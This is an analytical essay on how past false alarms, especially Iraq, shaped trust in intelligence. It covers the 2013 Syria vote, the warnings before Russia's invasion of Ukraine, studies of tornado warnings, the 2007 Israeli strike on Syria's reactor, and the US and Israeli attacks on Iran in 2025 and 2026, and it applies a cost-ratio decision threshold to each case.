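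- John McDonnell, a Labour opponent of the war, said that there was no longer automatic trust in a prime minister's judgment, and that "highly likely" and "some evidence" were not good enough.
- Peter Lilley, a Conservative, feared that a limited strike would create pressure to become more deeply involved.
- Nick Clegg, the deputy prime minister, said it would be a "double tragedy" if the memory of Iraq led Britain to abandon international law on chemical weapons.

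Only McDonnell's argument clearly shows a cry-wolf effect, because he believed the intelligence less after earlier intelligence had been wrong. Lilley's fear was about *F*. Iraq had shown that a war can go far worse than its planners expect, and a member who learned this should demand more evidence even from a perfectly reliable source. Straw's higher bar could come from either kind of reasoning. If the Iraq war had gone just as badly, Parliament would have had grounds for greater caution in 2013 even if Iraq had been found to have large stocks of chemical weapons.

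The committee's careful wording also seems to have hurt Cameron's case. He said the committee had followed the reforms made after the Butler review of the Iraq intelligence, and it stated its judgment as a probability, "highly likely." That phrase fairly described strong evidence, but doubters could quote such wording against the assessment.

Kaarbo and Kenealy found that most remarks about Iraq concerned how the government had made the decision in 2003, especially its handling of intelligence and legal advice. Members of every party used Iraq as a warning, which makes it less likely that the warning was only a debating tactic. But Kaarbo and Kenealy give more weight to other causes. Thirty Conservatives rebelled, many of whom already disliked Cameron's leadership, and only 31 of the 57 Liberal Democrats supported their own government. Party managers did little to win over wavering members.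 *Interpreting the Syria vote* offers another reading, in which members were arguing about Britain's proper role in the world.

The majority was only 13, so seven members could have reversed the result by changing sides. The memory of Iraq could easily have swayed seven people, and so could better party management. Cameron might therefore have won without the memory of Iraq, but we cannot conclude that Iraq alone defeated him.

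It is also unclear how much harm the defeat did. Two days later President Obama decided to ask Congress for approval, and before it voted, Russia and the United States agreed a plan under which Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The strikes might have destroyed much less. But Syria kept some of its weapons and used sarin again in 2017. In April 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May ordered strikes much like those Parliament had refused to support. The Hansard Society's *Does Parliament decide on war* notes that she did not hold a vote first and suffered little political damage.

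### Doubts before the invasion of Ukraine

In October 2021 US intelligence officials told the White House that Russia was probably preparing a major attack on Ukraine. Britain and the Baltic states came to share this view, but many others did not. Borrell (2022), then the European Union's foreign policy chief, admitted in *EU Ambassadors Annual Conference 2022* that the Americans had kept saying Russia would attack "and we were quite reluctant to believe it". Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) collected the doubters' reasons in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*.

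| Who doubted | Stated reasons |
|---|---|
| French military intelligence | Conquest would have a "monstrous" cost, Russia had other options, and any attack would wait for better weather |
| The head of German foreign intelligence | Russia was prepared to attack but had not yet decided to, and many other outcomes were possible |
| Other European officials | War would be a costly mistake for Vladimir Putin |
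| President Zelensky of Ukraine and his advisers | Putin was bluffing, and talk of invasion was frightening investors |
| Ukrainian commanders | The main attack would come in the east, and the ground north of Kyiv was unsuitable for an offensive |

Hardly any of these reasons concern the reliability of American intelligence. French military intelligence had its own clear picture of the Russian build-up. It disagreed with the Americans about what Putin would do, because its analysts thought an invasion would be a terrible mistake and assumed he would think so too. They were right that it would be a mistake, but Putin invaded anyway. The same mirror-imaging had led US analysts to underestimate Soviet missile forces in the 1960s.

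Iraq was on people's minds, but it does not seem to have been the main reason some disbelieved the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine, because the division between believers and doubters did not closely match their experience of the Iraq war. Britain had shared in the Iraq error and believed the warning. In Germany, the intelligence chief doubted it, while researchers at universities and think tanks published accurate warnings of their own. Tooze, in *Chartbook 199 How Putin's war dawned*, does identify the memory of Iraq as a theme of Politico's interviews with American officials about the crisis, and *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* connects French and German scepticism with past intelligence failures.

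Other false alarms were much more recent than Iraq. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and had not invaded. American and other officials then suggested that the attack might come on 20 January or 16 February 2022, and both dates passed without an invasion. The German intelligence chief later said the British and Americans had been right about the timing after being wrong before. These false alarms alone could reasonably have made someone trust Washington less in the third week of February. Iraq probably made it easier to dismiss the warnings, but it explains less of the disbelief than the doubters' ideas about Putin do.

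Disbelief harmed Ukraine. The army's commander had pressed for quicker mobilisation but met political resistance. When the invasion began on 24 February, Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. But Zelensky had serious reasons to avoid alarming the public. He put the economic cost of the invasion scare at more than $15 billion, and he feared that panic would empty the country before any fighting began. His *F* was therefore large even for a response as mild as telling the public that war was coming.

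The agencies that issued the warning predicted the invasion correctly but greatly overestimated the Russian army. The secretary of Ukraine's security council remembered being told that the country would fall in four or five days. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that American analysts, who had just seen the Afghan government collapse, may have been reluctant to be optimistic about another ally. Some critics think the overestimate delayed the supply of weapons to Ukraine, since governments are reluctant to arm a military they expect to lose soon.

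### Publishing the intelligence

American and British officials expected not to be believed and decided to publish much of what they knew. After President Biden saw the evidence in the autumn of 2021, he told officials to share it so that allies would at least treat an invasion as possible. In January 2022 the US government announced that Russian intelligence was recruiting Ukrainian officials for a new government. The British defence ministry published a map of likely invasion routes, which proved accurate. The BBC's *Ukraine* describes how unusual this was for people whose job is to keep secrets.

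Publication allowed doubters to check some of the evidence. In 2021 anyone could see the tanks in commercial satellite photographs, whereas only a few governments could have tested the claims about Iraqi factories in 2002. The photographs did not convince everyone, because they could not show what Russia's president intended, and the French changed their minds only on the evening before the invasion. The disclosures did not deter Russia either, but NDU Press (2023) points out that officials had several audiences, including policymakers at home and in allied countries. US intelligence chiefs believe the disclosures helped the allies respond together once the war started.

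The policy of publishing intelligence worked because the predictions came true. Huw Dylan, who studies intelligence at King's College London, welcomes the public use of intelligence but warns of its risks. Gustafson and colleagues report that later releases rested on weaker evidence. One US official said that "it doesn't have to be solid intelligence" if publishing it would get ahead of Putin. This lowers the threshold for a public warning and will produce more false alarms. If the agencies do it often, they could lose the trust they regained in 2022.

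### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

Researchers can't isolate the cry-wolf effect in Syria or Ukraine, because too many other things were going on. Tornado warnings offer a cleaner test. American forecasters issue many of them, and about three in four are false, so researchers can compare places where people have heard more false warnings with those where they have heard fewer.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of warnings in each area that proved false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, after allowing for other differences between tornadoes. The researchers concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by issuing more warnings, because the extra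 false alarms would cancel out the benefit of warning of more tornadoes.

But they measured casualties, not whether people ignored a warning. Surveys ask people what they did, but their results are mixed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 804 people and found that those in counties with more false warnings were less likely to take shelter. However, people's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. If residents do not know that their county has many false alarms, it is unclear how those alarms could discourage them from taking shelter, so some other difference between the counties may be responsible.

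Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, used four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the actual share of false warnings nor the number of warnings predicted whether people protected themselves. People who *thought* false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. The surveys relied on self-reports, which are a weak guide to what people do when the siren sounds, but the sample was much larger than Trainor's. The tornado studies suggest that false alarms make people less responsive in some places, but much less dependably than the proverb implies.

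Laboratory experiments show a stronger effect. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students responded to alarms at roughly the rate the alarms were true, answering about a quarter of them when a quarter were true.

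This is a poor strategy if the students could not tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a random quarter of the alarms will miss three quarters of the real emergencies. When all the alarms look alike, the threshold formula recommends answering every one if the 25% chance that an alarm is real is above the action threshold, and none if it is below. The experiment therefore suggests that false alarms can make people respond less even when responding is clearly worthwhile.

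Professionals with their own information behave differently. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. About 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted to them late. They could see the aircraft on their screens and had often begun to separate them before the alert sounded.

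The wording of a warning matters too. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer program. When many of the program's warnings were false, people trusted it less and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the false alarms made little difference, but telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

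### From tornadoes to weapons

Governments receive few warnings about weapons, so they cannot learn an agency's record the way the students learned an alarm's reliability. They may instead judge the agency by one memorable failure. Some loss of trust after such a failure is rational. Suppose a minister thinks that 20% of suspected states have a weapon, and that an agency detects 90% of real programmes and wrongly accuses 10% of innocent states. An accusation then has a 69% chance of being true. If a scandal persuades the minister that the agency accuses 30% of innocent states, the chance falls to 43%. A minister who acts only when the chance is above 50% would act on the same report before the scandal but not after it.

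Weather forecasters also have no reason to want a tornado, whereas many people came to believe that their governments had exaggerated the Iraqi threat in order to start a war. Evidence that the analysts' methods have improved will not reassure someone who suspects dishonesty. Evidence that outsiders can check is more useful, as the controllers' screens and the satellite photographs of Russian tanks suggest, but it cannot help much when the dispute is about a leader's intentions.

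Another reason the tornado results are a poor guide to the size of the effect is that sheltering takes only a few minutes, so people may do it even when they doubt the warning. Joining a war requires much more confidence in a report, and a small loss of trust is more likely to matter when the report was only just convincing enough.

Any lasting loss of trust belongs in *F* because it is a harm caused by acting on a false alarm. For an invasion, it is small compared with the deaths. A public accusation does almost no other harm, so lost trust may be most of *F*, and an official who leaves it out will set the threshold for speaking too low.

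## Syria's reactor, 2007: the same evidence and two different thresholds

Four years after the invasion of Iraq, Israel showed the US government photographs of a nuclear reactor that Syria was building in secret, and asked it to bomb the site. President Bush refused, and Israel bombed it itself. The two governments had shared their intelligence and agreed on nearly all the facts, so the case is close to an experiment in which the evidence stays the same and only the costs of a false alarm and a missed threat differ.

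### A reactor that nobody recognised

The reactor stood at al-Kibar, in a desert canyon about 900 yards from the Euphrates in eastern Syria. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), the transcript of a press briefing that April, construction probably began in 2001 with North Korean help. The reactor closely resembled the one at Yongbyon that makes North Korea's plutonium, a bomb material. No other country had built that type in 35 years. The Syrian reactor had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. The builders had added thin outer walls and a false roof to hide its shape.

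By 2003 US analysts thought Syria and North Korea were probably working together on something nuclear, but they did not know what or where. In 2005 they received indications of a project in one part of Syria, and satellite photographs then showed a large building there. It already looked finished from the outside and had no visible cooling system, so the analysts could not tell what it was for.

Israel also missed the reactor at first. World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* explains that few experts thought Syria was likely to have a secret nuclear programme, and that Israel looked harder only after Libya gave up its own in late 2003. In March 2007, agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission while he was out and copied files from his computer.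 *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that the files included about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the reactor building, some showing North Korean workers.

Israeli intelligence chiefs still disagree about whether the discovery of the reactor was a success. Tamir Pardo, a former head of the Mossad, called it a "resounding" failure in Israel Defense's *Former Mossad Chief on Syrian Reactor*, because the information arrived more than five years after construction began. Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018), in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, reply that it would have been a failure only if Israel had found the reactor after it started running. Yadlin ran military intelligence at the time, so he has a reputation to defend. Both agencies missed the reactor for years, but this did little harm because they found it just in time, largely because of one burglary.

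### What "low confidence" meant

Bush told his intelligence chiefs that the work "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence* describes the two independent reviews they used to avoid repeating the Iraq error. A private analyst was asked to make the case that the building was a reactor. He did not know where it was, but within days he identified its design as North Korean. A CIA team had orders to prove that the building was something else. It considered chemical weapons, rockets and a vanity project, and the best alternative it could find was that Syria had built a fake reactor. In 2002, by contrast, the CIA had declined even to get the rocket specifications that might have refuted its view of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

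At the 2008 briefing, officials gave reporters four judgments from the time of the strike:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium |
| The plutonium was for a weapons programme | Low |

The officials said they also believed the judgment in the last line and could see no other purpose for the reactor. They gave it low confidence only because the direct evidence was thin. They had found no reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a warhead. Michael Hayden, director of the CIA in 2007, wrote in Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011) that he had told Bush outright that al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme.

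Elliott Abrams, a deputy national security adviser who took part in the debate, thinks the agencies were protecting themselves. "Once burnt in Iraq, twice shy," he wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Syria, Iran, and American Credibility*. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that Hayden had shaped his presentation to discourage a strike. Hayden denied it, and *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, 2011) called Woodward's account misleading. If Woodward was right, the fear of a false alarm affected both Hayden's wording and Bush's threshold. But the missing plant was enough to justify the label, so the label is not good evidence of a motive.

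The failure to find a reprocessing plant should have changed the probability of a weapons programme very little. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) that he could not understand why the plant's absence had reassured anyone. The agencies had failed to recognise a reactor for years and could easily have overlooked another building. Syria also had no use for the plant until the reactor had run long enough to make plutonium. Suppose the probability of a weapons programme was 90% before the search, and that if there was one, the agencies had a 20% chance of finding a plant by then. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to 88%.

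Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, suggests one serious alternative in The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, which is that the plutonium may have been meant mainly for North Korea's bombs, at least until Syria had a reprocessing plant. US analysts considered this and decided that the reactor was probably for Syria's own use.

### Why Bush refused

Dick Cheney wanted an American air strike. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, now secretary of state, preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under international supervision, with force in reserve. When Bush asked in June whether anyone agreed with Cheney, nobody raised a hand. In July Bush told Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless US intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Bush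 wrote in his memoir that the agencies' assessment had "clarified my decision".

The participants' accounts all mention Iraq, but in different ways. Cheney wrote in his memoir that the evidence for the reactor was solid, and complained that the failure on Iraq was "still affecting our decision making", a cry-wolf effect inside the government. Hayden told Zenko's readers much the same thing more drily, recalling the agencies' poor record on "countries bordering the Euphrates River". Gates worried more about whether outsiders would believe the evidence. In a passage of his memoir reprinted in *Robert Gates on How Israel & Saudi Arabia Pressure US into Wars* (2014), he predicted "deep skepticism" abroad and said that people would see a strike as the act of "a trigger-happy administration".

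Gates's objection would have held even with perfect intelligence. An American strike on a real weapons plant could still have damaged the US position in Iraq and Afghanistan, which reduces the gain from striking and therefore *M*. Rice had lost faith in the Israeli army after its 2006 war in Lebanon with Hezbollah, a militia allied to Syria, and she feared a wider war. Zenko concludes that Bush's main concern was the risk to US interests if he attacked another Muslim country. High confidence in a weapons programme might therefore not have changed his answer, although Rice wrote that bombing on "uncertain intelligence" would have been reckless. The reason Bush gave Olmert was probably sincere, but it was also the easiest to defend.

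### Why Israel struck

Olmert regarded the reactor as a threat to Israel's existence. Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 under Prime Minister Menachem Begin, whose policy that no enemy in the region may acquire a nuclear weapon became known as the Begin doctrine.

He also thought there was little time. The Algemeiner's *Israel Admits Bombing Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007, Warns Iran* (2018) quotes an Israeli intelligence report of 30 March 2007, which said the reactor could start in about a year and labelled this an initial worst-case assessment. By early August, US analysts could see nothing left to build and thought the reactor might start within weeks or months. Bombing it once it was running could contaminate the Euphrates. Olmert expected Syria to use negotiations to stall until the reactor started, and Abrams wondered what would stop Syria from putting a kindergarten next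 to the site once it knew others had found the reactor.

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, did not accept the deadline. He argued that a careful attack soon after the reactor started would not contaminate the river, and he wanted to wait so that the army could prepare for Syrian retaliation. Retaliation was a serious danger because Syria bordered Israel and had an arsenal of missiles and chemical weapons.

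Israel tried to make retaliation less likely. Its military intelligence judged that Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president, would prefer to hide the reactor's existence, so he might not retaliate if the attack was small and Israel kept quiet about it. CIA analysts feared all-out war. Hayden later conceded in Ynetnews' *Ex-CIA director* that the analysts had been wrong and the head of the Mossad had been right.

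Shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor. According to Makovsky, the strike killed between ten and three dozen workers. Syria announced that the planes had dropped munitions on empty land, and it did not retaliate. In October it blew up what was left of the building and buried the rubble.

Bush had done nothing to prevent the attack. US officials said in 2008 that Israel had neither asked for nor received a green light, but an Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert took the absence of a red light as a green one. *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007* (Lobe, 2014) reprints a passage in which Gates also wrote of Bush's "green light to Olmert."

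The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, was allowed to visit al-Kibar for one day, in June 2008. Its inspectors found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli munitions. The IAEA (2010) also reported that Syria had sought graphite, barite and pumps that could have been for a reactor, and that other information contradicted its explanation for the barite. In June 2011 the agency's governing board adopted a resolution (IAEA, 2011) noting the agency's conclusion that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it. The conclusion did not establish what any plutonium from the reactor would have been used for. When Makovsky wrote in 2012, nobody had found a reprocessing plant, but Syria had not let anyone look for one.

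### Cost ratios that fit both decisions

Under the threshold formula, a strike is worthwhile when the cost ratio, *M*/*F*, is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. Neither government published a figure for *p*, the probability that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, but the formula gives the dividing line for any value:

| Probability of a weapons programme | Strike if *M*/*F* is above | In words |
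|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | A miss is worse than a mistaken strike |
| 60% | 0.67 | A mistaken strike is less than 1.5 times as bad as a miss |
| 80% | 0.25 | A mistaken strike is less than 4 times as bad |
| 90% | 0.11 | A mistaken strike is less than 9 times as bad |

If both governments put the probability at 80%, Israel's decision to strike was reasonable as long as it considered a missed threat more than a quarter as bad as a false alarm, and the US decision not to strike was reasonable as long as it considered a missed threat less than a quarter as bad. Israel would have met its condition on almost any view of the danger, because its leaders believed that the country's survival was at stake. It is harder to see why the United States would have met its own, since US officials also thought a Syrian bomb would be very dangerous.

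The thresholds differed partly because the United States had more time. Yadlin and Siman-Tov point out that Syria still needed a reprocessing plant and a missile that could carry a warhead. Another reason is that Hayden was sure Israel would attack if the United States did not. Suppose Washington would otherwise have thought the two errors equally bad, which gives a ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%. If it saw an 80% chance that Israel would destroy the reactor anyway, holding back would lose only a fifth of the benefit of a strike, so *M* would fall to a fifth of its value. A mistaken American strike would still damage America's reputation as much, so *F* would not change. The ratio would then be 0.2 and the threshold 83%. A president who saw an 80% probability that the threat was real would now decline to strike.

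*M* might even have been negative. If an American strike on a real weapons plant was likely to start a war whose harm outweighed the benefit of delaying the weapons program, then no probability would justify striking, and officials who believed this had no need to argue about confidence levels.

The two governments also disagreed about what counted as the threat, which explains some of the apparent difference in their thresholds. Bush wanted to know whether Syria had a weapons programme. The Jerusalem Post's *Book excerpt*, from a history of the strike by Yaakov Katz, describes Bush telling Olmert that the CIA could not find a weapons team. Olmert answered that one might be hidden in Syria's military research centre, and that the programme was dangerous even without one. For him the threat was an enemy with a plutonium reactor, and the probability of that was close to 100%.

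### If neither had acted, or the site had been harmless

According to the news agency JTA, Hayden told reporters in 2008 that the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full operation. At that rate, Syria could have had enough for three to six by the time civil war broke out in 2011, if it had found a supply of fuel. It would still have had to separate the plutonium and build the bombs.

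Islamic State later captured the area. In *The Begin Doctrine*, Yadlin (2018) argues that if the reactor had survived, the group could have obtained bomb material and perhaps a weapon. Obtaining material is much more plausible than obtaining a weapon, but neither possibility belongs in an assessment of the 2007 decision, because nobody could have foreseen them. Yadlin also says that destroying a reactor normally delays a determined government by only a few years, and that delay was the benefit Olmert could reasonably count on.

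The American plan was diplomacy backed by the threat of force, and it might have stopped the reactor. Syria's conduct after the strike suggests that Olmert was right to doubt it. Syria turned down repeated IAEA requests before allowing the one-day visit, nine months after the attack. In 2007 a delay that long would probably have given Syria time to start the reactor. But the IAEA's requests came without a threat of force, so they did not fully test Bush's plan.

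The harm done by a mistaken strike depends on the kind of mistake. If al-Kibar had been a secret reactor with no weapons programme, Syria would still have broken its agreement with the IAEA, and Assad would still have had a reason to keep quiet. If it had been an ordinary factory, he could have shown the ruins to journalists and inspectors, and would have had much more reason to retaliate. Israel's plan for avoiding war worked only if Syria was guilty, so the calm that followed the actual strike is a poor guide to *F*.

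Foreign governments might also have reacted more as they did to the 1981 attack on Osirak, which the UN General Assembly condemned by 109 votes to 2, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*. An American strike on a factory would have done even more damage, because it would have been the second false alarm in five years to end in an attack on an Arab country, and US troops were still fighting next door in Iraq. The photographs and the two reviews had made it very unlikely that the building was a factory, so even a very large *F* for bombing one did not rule out a strike.

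## Iran, 2007 to 2026: war despite an estimate that no bomb was being built

In December 2007, three months after Israel bombed Syria's reactor, US intelligence agencies published the main judgments of an estimate on Iran. They had concluded that Iran stopped working on nuclear weapons in 2003, and President Bush felt that this ruled out an attack. In March 2025 the agencies still thought that Iran was not building a bomb. Even so, President Trump ordered the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites that June, and the United States joined Israel in a much larger war against Iran in February 2026.

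### The 2007 estimate

In 2001 the agencies judged that Iran was running a nuclear weapons programme. In May 2005 they had high confidence that it was determined to develop weapons, though they thought outside pressure might dissuade it. If the weapons work stopped in autumn 2003, as they concluded in 2007, the 2001 judgment was right, and the 2005 warning came about a year and a half after the work ended.

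The agencies' forecasts of when Iran could have a bomb hardly changed. In 2005 they thought Iran was unlikely to have one before the early to mid-2010s. In 2007 they thought it would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for one sometime between 2010 and 2015.

Bush wrote in his memoir that he wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard to avoid repeating the Iraq error that they underestimated Iran. The timing counts against this. The alarming 2005 estimate came out two months after the Robb-Silberman Commission published its account of the Iraq failure, when analysts had good reason to be cautious, and they changed their minds only after new intelligence arrived in 2007. Analysts who mainly feared making a false accusation would also have been unlikely to declare with high confidence that Iran had run a secret weapons programme for years. The Iraq failure may have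 made them more willing to give up an old judgment, but that willingness improves an estimate only if the new evidence is good.

The charge that the estimate understated the threat is stronger when applied to its presentation. The agencies reported the halt in the first sentence and explained in a footnote that by "nuclear weapons program" they meant weapon design and secret uranium work, not the enrichment that Iran had declared. But enriched uranium is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and Iran was still learning to make it. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily have thought the danger had passed. Bush wrote that he could not have explained an attack on a country whose weapons programme his own agencies said was inactive.

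Later evidence mostly supported the main judgment. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003 and had done some scattered work afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. The agencies may have done worse on secret enrichment, which they thought Iran had probably not resumed by mid-2007. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and satellite photographs showed that construction had been under way in 2006. Israel and some experts still contend that Iran secretly preserved key parts of the weapons programme, according to a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

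### Plenty of uranium and no order to build

In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and accept strict inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. Trump later left the deal, and Iran responded by accumulating uranium enriched to 60%, according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear*.

Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, and 60% is much closer to that than it sounds. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the rare kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction, by removing the common kind. Natural uranium has about 7 uranium-235 atoms in every 1,000. A plant that kept all 7 would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60%, and only about 4 more to reach 90%.

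By late May 2025 Iran had about 409 kg of the 60% material, up from 275 kg in February. According to Just Security's *Why War?*, that was enough for nine weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in "probably less than one week". Iran would still have had to turn the uranium into metal and build the rest of the weapon. The agencies estimated that a finished bomb would take three to six months.

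FactCheck.org's *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* (2026) quotes the March 2025 judgment of US intelligence agencies that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented this judgment to Congress and added that Iran's uranium stockpile was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In May the IAEA reported no credible indications of an undeclared, structured weapons programme, though it too was seriously concerned about Iran's uranium enriched to 60%.

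Israeli intelligence looked at much the same information and reached a different conclusion. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to deter an Israeli attack, in 2024. The Israelis believed Iran had then decided to hurry towards a bomb to make up for the loss, and they reported "concrete progress" on weapon components. Israel and the United States agreed about Iran's uranium in 2025 but disagreed about what its leaders had decided, whereas in 2007 they had agreed about almost everything inside the Syrian reactor building.

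Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Four days later John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, told senators in a closed hearing that the lack of an order from Khamenei to build a bomb meant little. He compared Iran to a football team that had marched 99 yards to the one-yard line, and said nobody would claim that "they don't have the intention to score". When reporters asked Trump about Gabbard's testimony, he said, "I don't care what she said," and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. Hours before American bombers struck sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Gabbard said Iran could produce nuclear weapons "within weeks".

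Ratcliffe accepted the agencies' finding but argued for a low action threshold, saying that the United States should act anyway. An elected president is entitled to make that choice. Trump was also disputing the facts, which the agencies were in a better position to judge. Gabbard's announcement did not strictly contradict her testimony, because she had testified about what Iran had decided and was now describing what it could do. But "within weeks" was faster than the agencies' estimate of three to six months, and she spoke after the president had publicly said she was wrong. This does not prove that she was pressured, but her announcement is hard to read as a fresh assessment of the evidence.

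### The case for war in 2026

The fighting in June 2025 lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. On 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating, the United States and Israel attacked again. Trump said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild" its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States.

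Arms control experts told FactCheck.org there was no evidence of rebuilding. Satellite photographs from January showed repairs at Natanz and Isfahan, but some experts thought Iran was only checking the damage. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, said neither the IAEA nor independent analysts had found signs that Iran was preparing to enrich again, and that US intelligence had presented no such evidence to Congress. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, said no enrichment was taking place. A week before the war, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff had said Iran was probably a week away from bomb-grade material. That had been roughly true in May 2025, when the plants were running. The experts thought Iran would need months in 2026.

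The claim about missiles rested partly on a misreading. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that Iran could develop an intercontinental missile by 2035 if it chose to. Jeffrey Lewis, the arms control researcher who had criticised Bush's decision on al-Kibar, pointed out that the agency was describing the threats a planned American missile defence system might face in 2035, not predicting when Iran would build its first such missile. Lewis thought Iran would need at least two to three years to build one, so the danger could have come sooner than critics of the war supposed, but not "soon" in any ordinary sense. American intelligence agencies had also raised false alarms about this before. In 1999 they predicted that the United States would probably face such a missile from Iran by 2015.

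Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a reason that did not depend on the nuclear programme. He said that within 12 to 18 months Iran would have so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody would dare to attack it. This is the familiar argument for striking a rival before it becomes too strong. The concern had some basis, because Israeli intelligence had estimated in 2025 that Iran planned to expand its arsenal from about 2,500 ballistic missiles to 8,000 within two years. But that concern would justify attacking missile factories more directly than going to war to stop a bomb.

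The case for acting was much stronger in June 2025 than in February 2026. In 2025 Iran had working plants and a fast-growing stockpile. By 2026 it had apparently stopped enriching, and US intelligence agencies thought it needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. The second attack was far larger, even though the threshold formula requires better evidence for a more damaging response.

In 2007 the estimate had stopped Bush partly because he wanted to explain an attack to the public as a response to a weapons programme. If a president instead defines the threat as the ability to build a bomb, as Olmert did over al-Kibar, an estimate of intent does not restrain him in this way, since nobody disputed that Iran had most of that ability. The intelligence agencies can supply the probability in the formula, but the president decides whether to use it and what threshold to set.

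### Whether it was safe to wait

The best argument for the 2025 strikes is that the agencies might not have learned of an order to build a bomb until it was too late. If they had been sure to learn in time, the United States could have waited until Khamenei gave the order. Waiting would have gone wrong only if Iran had decided to build a bomb and the agencies had failed to notice in time to stop it.

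Suppose an attack in response to an order would have worked as well as one in June 2025. The chance that waiting fails is then the chance of an order multiplied by the chance of missing it. The last column shows how much worse a miss must be than a mistaken attack for an immediate attack to be justified:

| Chance of an order within a year | Chance of noticing in time | Chance that waiting fails | Attack at once if *M*/*F* is above |
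|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 19 |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 10% | 45% | 1.2 |

The figures are only illustrations, but they help to explain the disagreement. Israel put the chance of an order high and thought Iran had in effect already given one, while the US agencies thought it had not. Supporters of the strikes also tended to cite the week Iran needed to make the uranium, while critics cited the months it needed to finish the bomb. Months would have given the agencies more chances to notice, but the final work on a weapon is harder to watch than enrichment at declared plants, because a small team could do it in an ordinary workshop. US agencies had also missed a reactor in Syria for years. A sensible person could have put the chance of noticing anywhere from quite low to quite high.

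The strikes themselves lowered that chance. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors could measure the stockpile. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let them into the bombed sites since. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 13 November that Iran had told the agency it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

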